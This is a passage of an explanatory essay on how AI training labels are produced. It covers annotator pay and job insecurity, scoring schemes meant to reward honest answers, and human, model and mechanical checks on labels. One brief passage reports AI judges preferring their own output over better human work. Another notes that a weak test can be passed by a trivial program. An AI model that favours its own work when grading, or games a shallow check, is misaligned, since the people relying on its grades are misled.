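Somebody who labels photographs for fun has much less to lose. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports on research by Ter Hoeven and her team, who interviewed 137 European data workers face to face. They classify about 8% of data workers as "dependents", whose main source of income is this work, and found that this group suffered most from poor conditions. If the formula is roughly right, these workers also have the strongest reason to give the expected answer. Two annotators with the same opinion of a comment could then label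 it differently because one of them depends on the income.

### Paying for honesty without an answer key

Economists have responded by changing what the payment depends on. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) defines peer prediction as rewarding a worker based on other workers' reports rather than a known truth, and credits the idea to Miller and colleagues in 2005. Paying workers for matching each other's answers also fits this definition, but a good peer-prediction scheme sets payments so that workers earn the most by answering honestly, even when they expect to be outvoted.

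One simple way is to pay more for a match on a rare answer. Say annotators call 20% of a site's comments toxic. An annotator who finds a comment toxic thinks there is a 30% chance that a randomly chosen colleague will call it toxic too. An annotator who finds it harmless puts that chance at 17.5%. Since "not toxic" is four times as common as "toxic", the client pays 10 cents for a match on "toxic" and 2.5 cents for a match on "not toxic". The table shows the average earnings per label.

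| Annotator's honest view | Answers "toxic" | Answers "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.00 cents | 1.75 cents |
| Harmless | 1.75 cents | 2.06 cents |

Both annotators now earn more by being honest, although the first still expects the colleague to disagree. Finding a comment toxic is evidence that other people will too, which raises the chance that the colleague agrees from 20% to 30%, and the payment rewards that increase. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the same principle to language models, scoring an answer by how much it helps an observer predict another model's answer.

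Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't need the client to know in advance how common each answer is. Each annotator gives a label and also predicts what share of the panel will choose each label. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. For an annotator who chose label $k$, the score is

$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j \log\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

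Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the share of annotators who chose label $j$, $\bar{y}_j$ is the geometric average of all annotators' predictions of that share, and $y_j$ is this annotator's own prediction. The first part rewards the choice of label, and the second rewards an accurate prediction. The second part reaches its maximum of 0 when the prediction is perfect, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

The magpie comment shows how this works. Take a large panel in which 30% of the annotators know the slur. They call the comment toxic and correctly predict that 30% of the panel will do so. The other 70% see a remark about birds and predict that only 5% will call it toxic. With $\alpha$ set to 1 and natural logarithms, the scores are:

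| | Those who answer "toxic" | Those who answer "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Share who chose the answer | 30% | 70% |
| Average prediction of that share | 8.6% | 86.7% |
| Score for the label | 1.25 | −0.21 |
| Score for the prediction | 0 | −0.32 |
| Total | 1.25 | −0.54 |

A majority vote would discard the townspeople's answer, but the truth serum pays them the most for it. The scheme rewards people for reporting what they think, whether or not they are right. The scores would be exactly the same if 30% of the panel belonged to an internet group that wrongly believed magpies were a secret hate symbol and knew that outsiders had never heard of the theory.

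Prelec's proof that honesty pays also depends on several assumptions:

- The panel is large.
- Everybody starts with the same general idea of how opinions vary, and people who share an opinion draw the same conclusion from it about everyone else.
- Annotators try to maximise their score.
- The other annotators answer honestly.

The second assumption is doubtful even for the magpie comment, because outsiders who have never heard of the slur don't start with the same idea of how opinions vary as the townspeople do.

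The last assumption can fail because annotators may all earn more by using the same shortcut. Under the simpler scheme, which pays 10 cents for a match on "toxic" and 2.5 cents for a match on "not toxic", annotators earn an average of 2.25 cents per label when everybody reads the comments and answers honestly. If 20% of comments contain a swear word and everybody labels exactly those comments toxic, all the labels match and the average rises to 4 cents. The work is also quicker. An annotator who kept reading carefully while the others looked for swear words would match them less often and earn less. A few gold labels for comments with friendly swearing would expose the shortcut, but the scheme was supposed to avoid the need for gold labels.

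Researchers are still trying to improve these schemes. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* proposes a score that needs no second worker because it compares a worker's repeated attempts at the same task with their attempts at different ones. An annotator who keeps making the same mistake could presumably still score well. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) warns that rewarding effort may disadvantage people with little time or little experience of the task.

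There is little public evidence that labelling platforms pay annotators in any of these ways, and the arrangements that workers describe are much cruder. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) grew out of work with a cryptocurrency team, so the theory interests some people outside universities. But a platform that used the truth serum would have to ask for a prediction with every label, which takes time, and then explain a logarithmic score to people who want to know what they will earn.

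### What a bonus buys

The effect of pay on labels is hard to isolate in ordinary projects, because well-paid projects also tend to differ in their instructions, tasks and annotators. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen avoided this problem in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2024) by assigning pay and instructions at random. They recruited 307 people on Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and had each label the same 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for wheelchair users.

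One group received the full rules, which said that an entrance must have no steps, except a doorstep of up to 2 cm, and that any ramp must have a handrail. Another group received a shorter version that left out the handrail and the 2 cm limit. A third received only a general standard, that wheelchair users must be able to get in without another person's help. Half the annotators could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct.

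Accuracy was 85.6% with full rules, 76.8% with incomplete rules and 74.9% with the general standard. The bonus made much less difference, with 80.1% accuracy for annotators who could earn it and 78.2% for those who couldn't. Its effect was statistically significant only among annotators with the full rules, who reached 86.7% with the bonus. Annotators who could earn the bonus spent 27% longer on each photograph (3.14 seconds versus 2.47), so the money seemed to make them work more carefully.

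The full rules had a big advantage partly because one of the researchers had made the answer key by applying those same rules. An annotator given only the general standard might see a gentle ramp with no handrail, judge correctly that a wheelchair user could get up it alone, and be marked wrong for missing a requirement they had not been told about. The gap between the groups was largest on entrances labelled in the key as having barriers, where average accuracy was 76% with the full rules and 60% with the general standard.

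Laux and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that even the annotators with the full rules made mistakes, that differing interpretations of accessibility are undesirable, and that the rules came from German building codes. These are good reasons for a client to adopt the rules, but they don't show that the other annotators were wrong about which entrances a wheelchair user could manage.

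The effect of the bonus is easier to interpret among the annotators with full rules, because they knew the definition the researchers would mark them against. They could earn more by applying it carefully, and they did. The bonus rewarded annotators with the general standard for agreeing with a definition they had never seen. They could not learn about the handrail by trying harder, though they had plenty of reason to try. Someone who is right 75% of the time wins the bonus about 53% of the time, and someone who is right 86% of the time wins it about 85% of the time.

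The size of the bonus relative to ordinary pay is also unclear. The paper describes the £4.50 base payment both as an hourly rate and as the fee for a study that took 4.68 minutes on average. If it was the fee, the annotators earned nearly £58 an hour before any bonus. If it was an hourly rate, they earned about 35p for the task, and the bonus was more than eight times as much. Either way, a single short job can't show what happens when annotators fear rejection or need the next contract, and the study tested a bonus for accuracy rather than a higher wage.

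Financial incentives also improved performance on uninteresting tasks in several meta-analyses (pooled results from many studies) cited by Laux and colleagues. The meta-analyses had conflicting results for interesting tasks, where payment may weaken people's own motivation. That could matter for experts who enjoy judging difficult cases.

### What workers say about the pressure

Evidence about rejection, removal and time limits comes mainly from workers' accounts. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews, conducted between April and July 2025. AWU-CWA is a union of workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and TechEquity is a campaign group. Both want better conditions for data workers. They found respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. The survey's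 percentages therefore describe its respondents, not the whole industry.

Only 14% of the respondents said their employer's standards for keeping the job were completely clear, and 36% called them very unclear. About a third had been suspended at some point, mostly without pay. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to complete the task accurately. The median respondent worked 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour, or the $435 a week in the earlier example.

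The summary is sometimes more dramatic than the data. According to the summary, 87% of respondents are "regularly" assigned tasks for which they lack adequate training. In the detailed results, 20% reported this several times a day and 26% several times a week, but another 37% reported it at least once a month.

The interviews show more directly how pay can affect a label. One worker who checked whether YouTube videos broke the rules said that a video could last three hours while the pay covered five minutes, and that this limit made it harder to be accurate. Another described tasks that expired after an hour, leaving the worker with no pay for the time already spent. An annotator who is about to run out of time on such a task has good reason to submit whatever label is ready.

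Disagreeing with a reviewer could also lower a worker's score. A former worker for Outlier, a platform for training chatbots, had expertise in business and described being marked down by a reviewer who had none. The worker could appeal, but managers advised doing more tasks to raise the average score. The worker also said the projects were subjective but the company liked to call them objective.

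According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage its raters to skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who knows no chemistry can still judge whether an answer about chemistry is clearly written, but the score may then be mistaken for a judgement of the whole answer.

Workers often have to guess what the client wants, as the team at the petrol station in Buenos Aires did. One contractor on Google projects told the interviewers that nobody would clearly explain what data the company was collecting or why. Such testimony is good evidence of the pressure, because workers know whether they had time to watch a video. It is much weaker evidence of how many labels it changes, because nobody compared the hurried labels with labels the same workers gave when they had enough time.

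### Low-paid labelling in 2025 and 2026

A lot of labelling is still very badly paid. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports from Kenya that data labellers often earn a few dollars a day and are mostly managed by algorithms. Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame for an AI company, then worked a second job posing as a sex chatbot. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and against strict confidentiality agreements. He too therefore has an interest in how people see the industry, but his account of his own working day doesn't depend on a survey sample.

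Hourly rates can also hide a lot of unpaid time. Two-thirds of the respondents in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone with 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid hours of waiting earns $11.76 for each hour at the computer. Hourly earnings on Mechanical Turk may be far lower. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a letter in which legislators cited an estimated median of $1.77 an hour and warned that such conditions put the quality of AI systems at risk. The warning is plausible, but the wage estimate alone doesn't show that the labels are bad.

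### Professionals who write rubrics

At the other end of the market, AI companies hire professionals to define good work in their own fields. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports rates of $100 an hour or more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and new graduates with advanced degrees. Some are journalists. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* explains that judging whether a text is clear and accurate is editorial work.

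Most of the high pay figures come from companies that are recruiting. Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells training data to AI developers, claims on its website that its contractors earn an average of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Its advertised rates ranged from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or roughly an hour and a half of work at $86 an hour. These figures suggest that a high hourly rate doesn't always mean a good income, though they date from different months and may not cover the same people.

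Many of these professionals write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Mercor's chief executive discusses why AI companies need rubrics more than raw text. He has a point, even though he has a financial interest in selling rubrics. Few kinds of professional work have an automatic test of quality, and a rubric lets a company grade thousands of answers without asking an expert about each one.

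*You Could Be Next* (2026), Josh Dzieza's feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers in this business. Katya, a former content marketer, joined a Mercor project on which hundreds of people wrote questions for a chatbot, each with an ideal answer and a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. Each task took several hours. Other workers grade the checklists, and still others use them to grade chatbot answers. Katya never learned whose chatbot it was, because managers referred only to "the client".

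A rubric can make one professional's preference look like a fact about the answer. Suppose a lawyer writes criteria for a letter to a landlord who won't return a deposit. The lawyer gives points for stating the legal deadline and deducts points for threatening to sue, believing that threats make landlords stubborn. Another lawyer might consider the threat essential. Graders who apply the first lawyer's rubric will agree almost perfectly, but only about whether a letter meets that lawyer's criteria. The second lawyer's rubric might have been better if the client's users mostly face landlords who ignore polite letters, but neither lawyer knows who the users are.

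Some clients want rubrics only for tasks that their AI still fails. The former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about two-hour tasks that paid nothing unless the worker got the AI to fail. A worker who writes both the task and the rubric may find it easiest to make a good answer fail by adding an unreasonable criterion, such as a requirement to cite one particular court case. Dzieza doesn't report anyone doing this, and reviewers might catch it. The incentive is strongest when models improve and real failures become hard to find. One linguist told Dzieza that he had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, until the models got so good that he was lucky to manage one.

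### Insecure work at professional rates

Nearly all of the Mercor workers Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose and pay fell as projects continued. Katya's third project was nearly identical to her first, but she had to complete a harder task in the same time for $8 an hour less. A retail expert had her target time for one type of task cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, and she eventually asked chatbots for help, which her contract forbade.

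One worker, Chris, saw colleagues disappear from the project the day after they admitted to exceeding a target time. He began turning off the tracking software and finishing tasks for free. The client's records then understate how long the work takes, and a manager who relied on them might reasonably shorten the target again, which would make the problem worse for everyone.

Pay cuts also affect who does the labelling. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta on which about 5,000 people tagged videos for $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job for $16. According to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, contractors had expected the original project to run until December. Katya was also invited and turned the offer down. If people with other options leave, those who stay are the ones who urgently need the money, and they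 have more to lose by disagreeing with anyone.

Confidentiality agreements add to this dependence. Mercor's contractors can't name the client, even to colleagues, and can describe their work only in general terms, so they can't use their experience to get a better job elsewhere. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry for about a decade, told Dzieza that for AI companies "this silence is like their pricing power".

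Mercor replies that this is project-based contract work, which can pause or end as a client's needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Dzieza's other interviews partly support this. An AI company finds that its model is weak in chemistry, buys a batch of data from chemists, and pauses the project to see whether the data helped. It may then want a slightly different kind of data that takes longer to produce. If so, the labelling company's cost estimate is too low, and it cuts pay or shortens the target times, which puts more pressure on annotators even if neither company wants worse labels.

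### Better pay and honest disagreement

If clients paid well and gave people enough time, careless mistakes would become rarer, but two thoughtful readers would still disagree about "Typical of you lot", and two lawyers on $150 an hour would still disagree about the letter to the landlord. Laux and colleagues' experiment fits this. Their bonus helped people apply a clear definition but had no significant effect on people who had to work out their own.

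However, the objection assumes that honest disagreements already appear in the data. Annotators who lose money or work by dissenting hide some of their disagreements, and a fairer system would reveal more of them. A client who judged that system by how often annotators agreed would then think it had made the labels worse.

Another problem with the objection is that what the pay depends on matters more than the amount. If the client in the first example doubles the payment for matching the majority to 20 cents, the gain from lying also doubles, from 4 cents to 8. A high hourly wage can also give annotators a reason to lie if the job is insecure. A lawyer who works 29 hours a week at $100 an hour would lose $11,600 in four weeks without work. With the same one-in-a-thousand risk of removal, the gain from hiding an unpopular answer is $4.64, even if the client pays nothing extra for a match.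 Higher pay may attract better annotators and still give them more reason to hide unpopular answers.

A client can avoid much of this by paying annotators for their time and by checking for carelessness only with the kind of item Fleisig and colleagues recommend, on which no reasonable person could disagree. For other items, it could ask annotators who disagree with the majority to explain why, and pay them for the time they spend writing the explanation. A townsperson could then label the magpie comment toxic and explain the slur without losing work.

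## Can AI models or mechanical checks supply the truth instead?

A client can try to avoid the problems of pay, pressure and disagreement by relying less on annotators and instead having an AI model assign the labels or using a mechanical check, such as running a program to see whether it works. An AI model's labels are cheap, but someone still has to verify them. A mechanical check can settle a question conclusively, but often a narrower one than the client cares about.

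AI models enter labelling in three ways:

- The model labels the items alone, and people check a sample at most.
- The model suggests a label, and an annotator confirms or changes it.
- An annotator who is supposed to work unaided secretly asks a model.

Munir and colleagues describe a shift from people writing labels to people checking a model's labels, and more recently to models labeling alone. When a dataset has millions of items, people can inspect only a few of them.

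### How far a suggested label pulls people

Seeing a model's suggestions can greatly change which labels most annotators choose. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had online workers tag 200 quotes from New York group conversations about Covid vaccines and community support, using 20 tags such as "getting back to normal". A tag counted if at least three of five workers chose it. Without suggestions, majorities chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had given the same quotes. When other workers saw GPT-4's tags as suggestions, their majorities chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how they were displayed. The workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident.

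The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the community. Majorities working unaided found people "basing decisions on data" in four quotes, compared with 19 for majorities who had seen GPT-4's tags.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4's output against both sets of human labels using F1, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when a model misses tags or adds wrong ones. The same output scored 0.47 against labels from people who worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

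It is easy to overlook a fitting tag when choosing from 20, and the suggestions may have helped the workers notice ones they would have missed. Nobody knows which tags were right, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the suggestions helped the workers or the workers just copied them.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with a right answer. The researchers showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure presented as extracted by an AI, though the researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors. Four of the seven tables that counted towards the score had a wrong figure. People judged about two-thirds of the seven correctly, while rejecting every figure without looking would have scored 57%.

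How often people caught an error depended on its type. They caught 82% of misspelt figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. Anyone can see these errors by comparing two numbers. People caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, so human review left most of the errors that depend on what the label means.

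Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other half, both right and wrong ones, so their accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, so even a label for a number printed in a table depended partly on who checked it.

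Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so the 31% may reflect the difficulty of the task more than the influence of the suggestions. In a hiring experiment that did include such a group, participants showed little bias when they chose between job applicants unaided, but followed an AI's severely biased picks around 90% of the time (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025).

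### When annotators secretly use a model

Annotators' secret use of AI is harder to study because they have good reason to hide it. The retail expert on the Mercor project, for instance, broke her contract by using chatbots.

A simple calculation shows why the client might not notice. Suppose five annotators label yes-or-no items and are each right 80% of the time, a model is right 90% of the time, and all errors are independent. If the annotators work unaided, their majority is right 94% of the time, and the model scores 85% against the majority's labels. Now suppose two of the five copy the model. The majority is still right 94% of the time, so the client finds nothing unusual in a spot check. But the model's score rises to 94%, because the model now shares 87% of the majority's mistakes.

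### Models that label alone

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models matched or beat online workers on fairly objective tasks, such as picking out names in a text, but struggled more with subjective ones.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared 13 models with people on yes-or-no questions from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. In the seven studies where people agreed most, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with people between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, people's average alpha with each other was 0.28, and the same models had alphas with people between 0.29 and 0.44.

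Nakamura and colleagues also separated clear texts from contested ones. They took two of their three human coders, called a text clear if those two agreed, and compared the models with the third. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched the third coder on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of contested ones. The models also disagreed with each other more on contested texts. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for court opinions, where models were less certain about questions that divided human annotators.

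Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a model and a careful person disagree, the person's label should not automatically take precedence. That seems right, but their comparison favors the models. The three coders were the researchers themselves, who had no training on the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. They also drafted the instructions with the help of GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested.

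Contested texts may still have a right answer. People doing long multiplication in their heads would disagree mostly on the same hard problems, even though each has one answer. Nakamura and colleagues found better evidence of ambiguity when they rewrote the instructions for one study. Alpha between the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, so unclear instructions had probably caused much of the disagreement.

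For texts that stay ambiguous, they suggest reporting a range. Let $A_i$ be 1 if text $i$ is ambiguous and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if its label is yes. The share of yes texts, $\theta$, then lies between two limits:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-A_i)Y_i \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(1-A_i)Y_i + A_i\right]$$

If 30 of 100 texts are clearly yes and 20 are ambiguous, the share of yes texts is between 30% and 50%. Disagreement between models helps find the ambiguous texts, and a random sample that people have checked corrects the estimate. The sample matters because models that misread a text in the same way will agree, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

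### Do models beat people on contested items?

Some studies have found that AI judges agree with people more often than people agree with each other on the items that people dispute most. This can happen even if the judge is useless. Dee and Eli disagreed on ten comments, so their agreement on those ten is 0%. A third judge has to side with one of them each time, so its agreement with the two of them averages 50%, even if it chooses by flipping a coin.

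He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, looked for this effect in three published tests of AI judges on software tasks by substituting each human rater in turn for the AI. On disputed summaries of computer code, the human stand-in seemed to beat the humans at judging whether a summary covered the content, just as GPT-4-turbo had.

The usual comparison also favours the AI because it scores the AI against the median of all the raters but scores people against each other, and a median is steadier than one person's rating. He and colleagues therefore compared each person with the median of the remaining raters. By that standard, the best AI judge from each original study scored below the human baseline overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently score better.

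On other tasks the gap is small. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which asked whether chatbot responses broke particular rules, an AI judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. But an AI judge can have similar overall agreement and still draw a particular distinction differently from people. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used four categories for what happened to a chatbot's claim after a user challenged it. The AI judge's kappa with a person was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two people. But when the two people agreed, the judge gave the same answer only 44.9% of the time. With two categories, for whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim, the judge matched their shared answer 85.2% of the time.

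### What matching the majority proves

If a model matches the majority label on 95% of items, its accuracy can differ from the majority's by at most five percentage points. If the majority is right 94% of the time, the model is right at least 89% of the time. But if the majority is right only 60% of the time, perhaps because few annotators know the dialect, a model with the same 95% match is right at most 65% of the time.

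Any reason to doubt the majority label is therefore also a reason to doubt a model's score for agreeing with it. If the annotators were hurried, or the client's form left out the right answer, the model gets credit for reproducing the resulting label. A model trained on enough local news to recognise "magpie" as a slur would lose a point for labelling the comment toxic. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) warns that removing people completely makes evaluation circular, because synthetic data need an outside reference.

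Using a model to supply the truth is especially circular when it judges its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The models also preferred their own output to human work that people had judged better by hand, using Epoch's standard. If Epoch had used the models' preferences as labels, the weaker work would have been labelled correct.

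Stronger models may not reduce this bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse. Garg (2026), however, found in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* that AI judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. Models trained to have different characters still gave the same stories different scores, so a client who replaces annotators with a model has to decide whose judgement to use.

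### What mechanical checks establish

Running a program shows what it does, whatever anyone thinks of the code, but somebody has to write the test. If a test of a sorting program checks only that the output is in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. A better test compares the output with the expected answer for 50 lists. A program that passes works on those 50 lists, provided the expected answers are right.

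A proof checker gives a more general guarantee. Lean is a language in which people or AI models can write mathematical statements and proofs. Its core program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is proved, no matter who wrote the proof or how surprising mathematicians find the result.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that two ways of counting give the same number, and writes this as $a - b = 0$. Lean will accept a proof even if $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 5. The proof is valid, but it shows only that $a$ is no larger than $b$. Reading the statement is usually far less work than checking a long proof, so Lean removes most of the need for human judgement, though the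 part that remains is important.

Sensors also measure only what people set them up to measure, and Högberg and colleagues note that money or the available tools may determine which measurements exist. In the Mars catalogue, for example, a crater counted as "fresh" only if earlier and later images could date it.

Suppose two meteorites hit Mars on the same day and leave similar craters. A spacecraft had photographed the first spot a year earlier but never the second, so only the first crater counts as fresh. If somebody then finds an old image of the second spot, that crater's label changes even though the crater is the same.

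Anyone using the same images and definition should produce the same crater labels, but those labels record whether the images are enough to date a crater, not how old it is. A program that correctly recognised the second crater as recent from its sharp edges would be marked wrong.

Later outcomes can correct an expert's opinion, but often only for some cases. Suppose a radiologist screens 1,000 women, ten of whom have cancer, and sends 100 for biopsy, including eight of the ten. Engineers who use only the scans with biopsy results will find eight cancers and conclude that the radiologist missed none, when the radiologist actually missed two. A pathologist must still read the biopsy tissue, so a biopsy replaces one expert's judgement with another's, based on better evidence.

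Acting on a prediction can change the outcome too. A college might use a model to predict which students will fail to graduate, then give those students a tutor. If some of them graduate because of the tutor, the model's predictions about them will look wrong in the records, even though they would have come true without help.

### Where the demand for judgement has gone

Some questions have an answer whether or not anyone labels the item, such as whether a formal statement follows from the axioms, whether a program returns the right number, or whether a lump contains cancer cells. Better evidence can show that a label for one of these questions is wrong. Other questions have no answer apart from somebody's standard, such as whether "Typical of you lot" is toxic or which of two letters to a landlord is better. A client can supply a standard, such as the rule about two bent panels, but no check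 on the panels can show that the client chose the right rule.

AI companies have less reason to pay people for answers that a machine can check. With a good automatic test, a company can let a model attempt a task a million times and grade every attempt cheaply. Models can also replace online workers on many clear labelling tasks. Most of what companies still have to buy is judgement that no test supplies, including the rubrics that professionals write.

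Recent evaluations fit this account, though they don't measure how much spending has moved. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that benchmarks often keep to tasks that are easy to grade, and that judging models on Epoch's real work took more effort. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes using 14 specialised data partners to make 206 tasks for a benchmark of professional work in fields such as law, biology and finance. The benchmark also covers software engineering, so clients evidently still want experts in fields where mechanical checks exist.

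Design has no mechanical check like Lean. Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) ranks AI models by blind votes between designs for real client briefs, and includes human designs that it calls "golden". The AI system Gestalt came first, and the golden designs came second.

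## What an accuracy score means when the labels are in doubt

If Contra Labs had scored every design by how closely it resembled the golden one, Gestalt would have lost points wherever its design was better. Accuracy has the same weakness, because it counts every mismatch with the recorded label against the program.

### How wrong labels change a score

Say a program is right about a share $a$ of yes-or-no items, and a share $e$ of the labels are wrong. Output and label match when both are right or both are wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, then

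$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect program would score 90%, and a program that is right 95% of the time would score 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%.

A rival program that has learned to repeat all of the annotators' mistakes scores 100% against their labels, although it is right only 90% of the time. A client who chooses by score will therefore pick the worse program.

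The rival doesn't have to repeat every mistake to come out ahead. Let $c$ be the share of items on which program and label are both wrong. They are then both right on $a - e + c$ of the items, so the score is

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a - e + 2c$$

For the better program, $c$ is 0.5%. A program that is right 90% of the time gets a higher score once $c$ exceeds 3%, which means it needs to share only a little over three of every ten of its mistakes with the annotators. It would share one by chance, and it can easily share more when the same people labelled the training data and the test set.

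A very high score can be a bad sign. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a program that answers every item correctly will score only 90%. A program that scores 97% must have reproduced wrong labels on at least 7% of the items.

### ImageNet with corrected labels

Northcutt and colleagues looked for this effect in 2021, after searching ten test sets for wrong labels. They estimated that the share of wrong labels ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw's sketches. ImageNet's share was about 6%, and for 1,428 of its 50,000 test images, most of the workers who checked the image agreed on a single label that differed from the original.

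They then rescored 34 published image-recognition programs. Correcting the labels hardly changed the programs' ranking on the whole test set, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the 1,428 corrected images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large program, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger programs learn more of the annotators' systematic mistakes.

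Part of this reversal is automatic. The original and corrected labels differ on every one of these images, so a program that matches one can't match the other. The choice of images also favored programs that resemble a ResNet-50. An image entered the set only if workers preferred the answer suggested by the program that had flagged it, and for ImageNet that program was a ResNet-50. ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

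Some of the corrections may also be wrong. Experts who reviewed a sample of the flagged images found a single better label for 17.7% of them, while the workers had found one for 24.7% of the same images. The experts therefore did not support at least a quarter of the workers' corrections in that sample, and NASNet may have been right about some of those images. The experiment shows that programs differ in how often they reproduce doubtful labels, but it is weak evidence that small programs classify images more accurately.

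The experts also looked at 1,000 images that nothing had flagged and found a problem with 16% of the labels. That would put ImageNet's total error rate closer to 20% than 6%. But in more than half of these cases, the picture showed two things from ImageNet's list and the label named only one, because ImageNet allows one label per picture. A different single label would have been better for only 3.2% of the unflagged images.

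### Good models and bad answer keys

When a model is poor, most of the answers marked wrong really are wrong. As models improve, their own mistakes become rarer while the mistakes in the answer key stay where they are. With 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong and independent mistakes, the formula gives:

| Program is right | Items marked wrong | Share of those where the label is at fault |
|---|---|---|
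| 80% of the time | 26% | 31% |
| 95% of the time | 14% | 68% |
| 99% of the time | 11% | 92% |

This is probably one reason audits in 2025 and 2026 have found so many faults in tests for language models. It also means that when a strong model disagrees with a gold label, it is worth checking the label for a mistake.

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The team at first marked several of these 49 answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts who had written the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer was correct in every one of these cases. No model solved the remaining problem, which was to find the equation behind a given curve and depended partly on a play on words in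 the question.

A model's answer prompted the experts to look again, but they didn't treat it as correct just because the model gave it. They could redo the calculation and find the slip. However, a check that starts from disagreements can't find a mistake that Astra and an expert both made.

With only 50 problems, each faulty solution can change a score by two percentage points. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46, all of which Astra also solved. If the faulty solutions had been for the three problems that Astra solved and Opus missed, and nobody had corrected them, Astra would also have scored 46.

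### Six physics tests

Ordinary benchmarks can have far more faults than this. A 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, were probably wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite this audit in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, for which they had physicists check six physics benchmarks, including the physics part of that exam (HLE-Physics).

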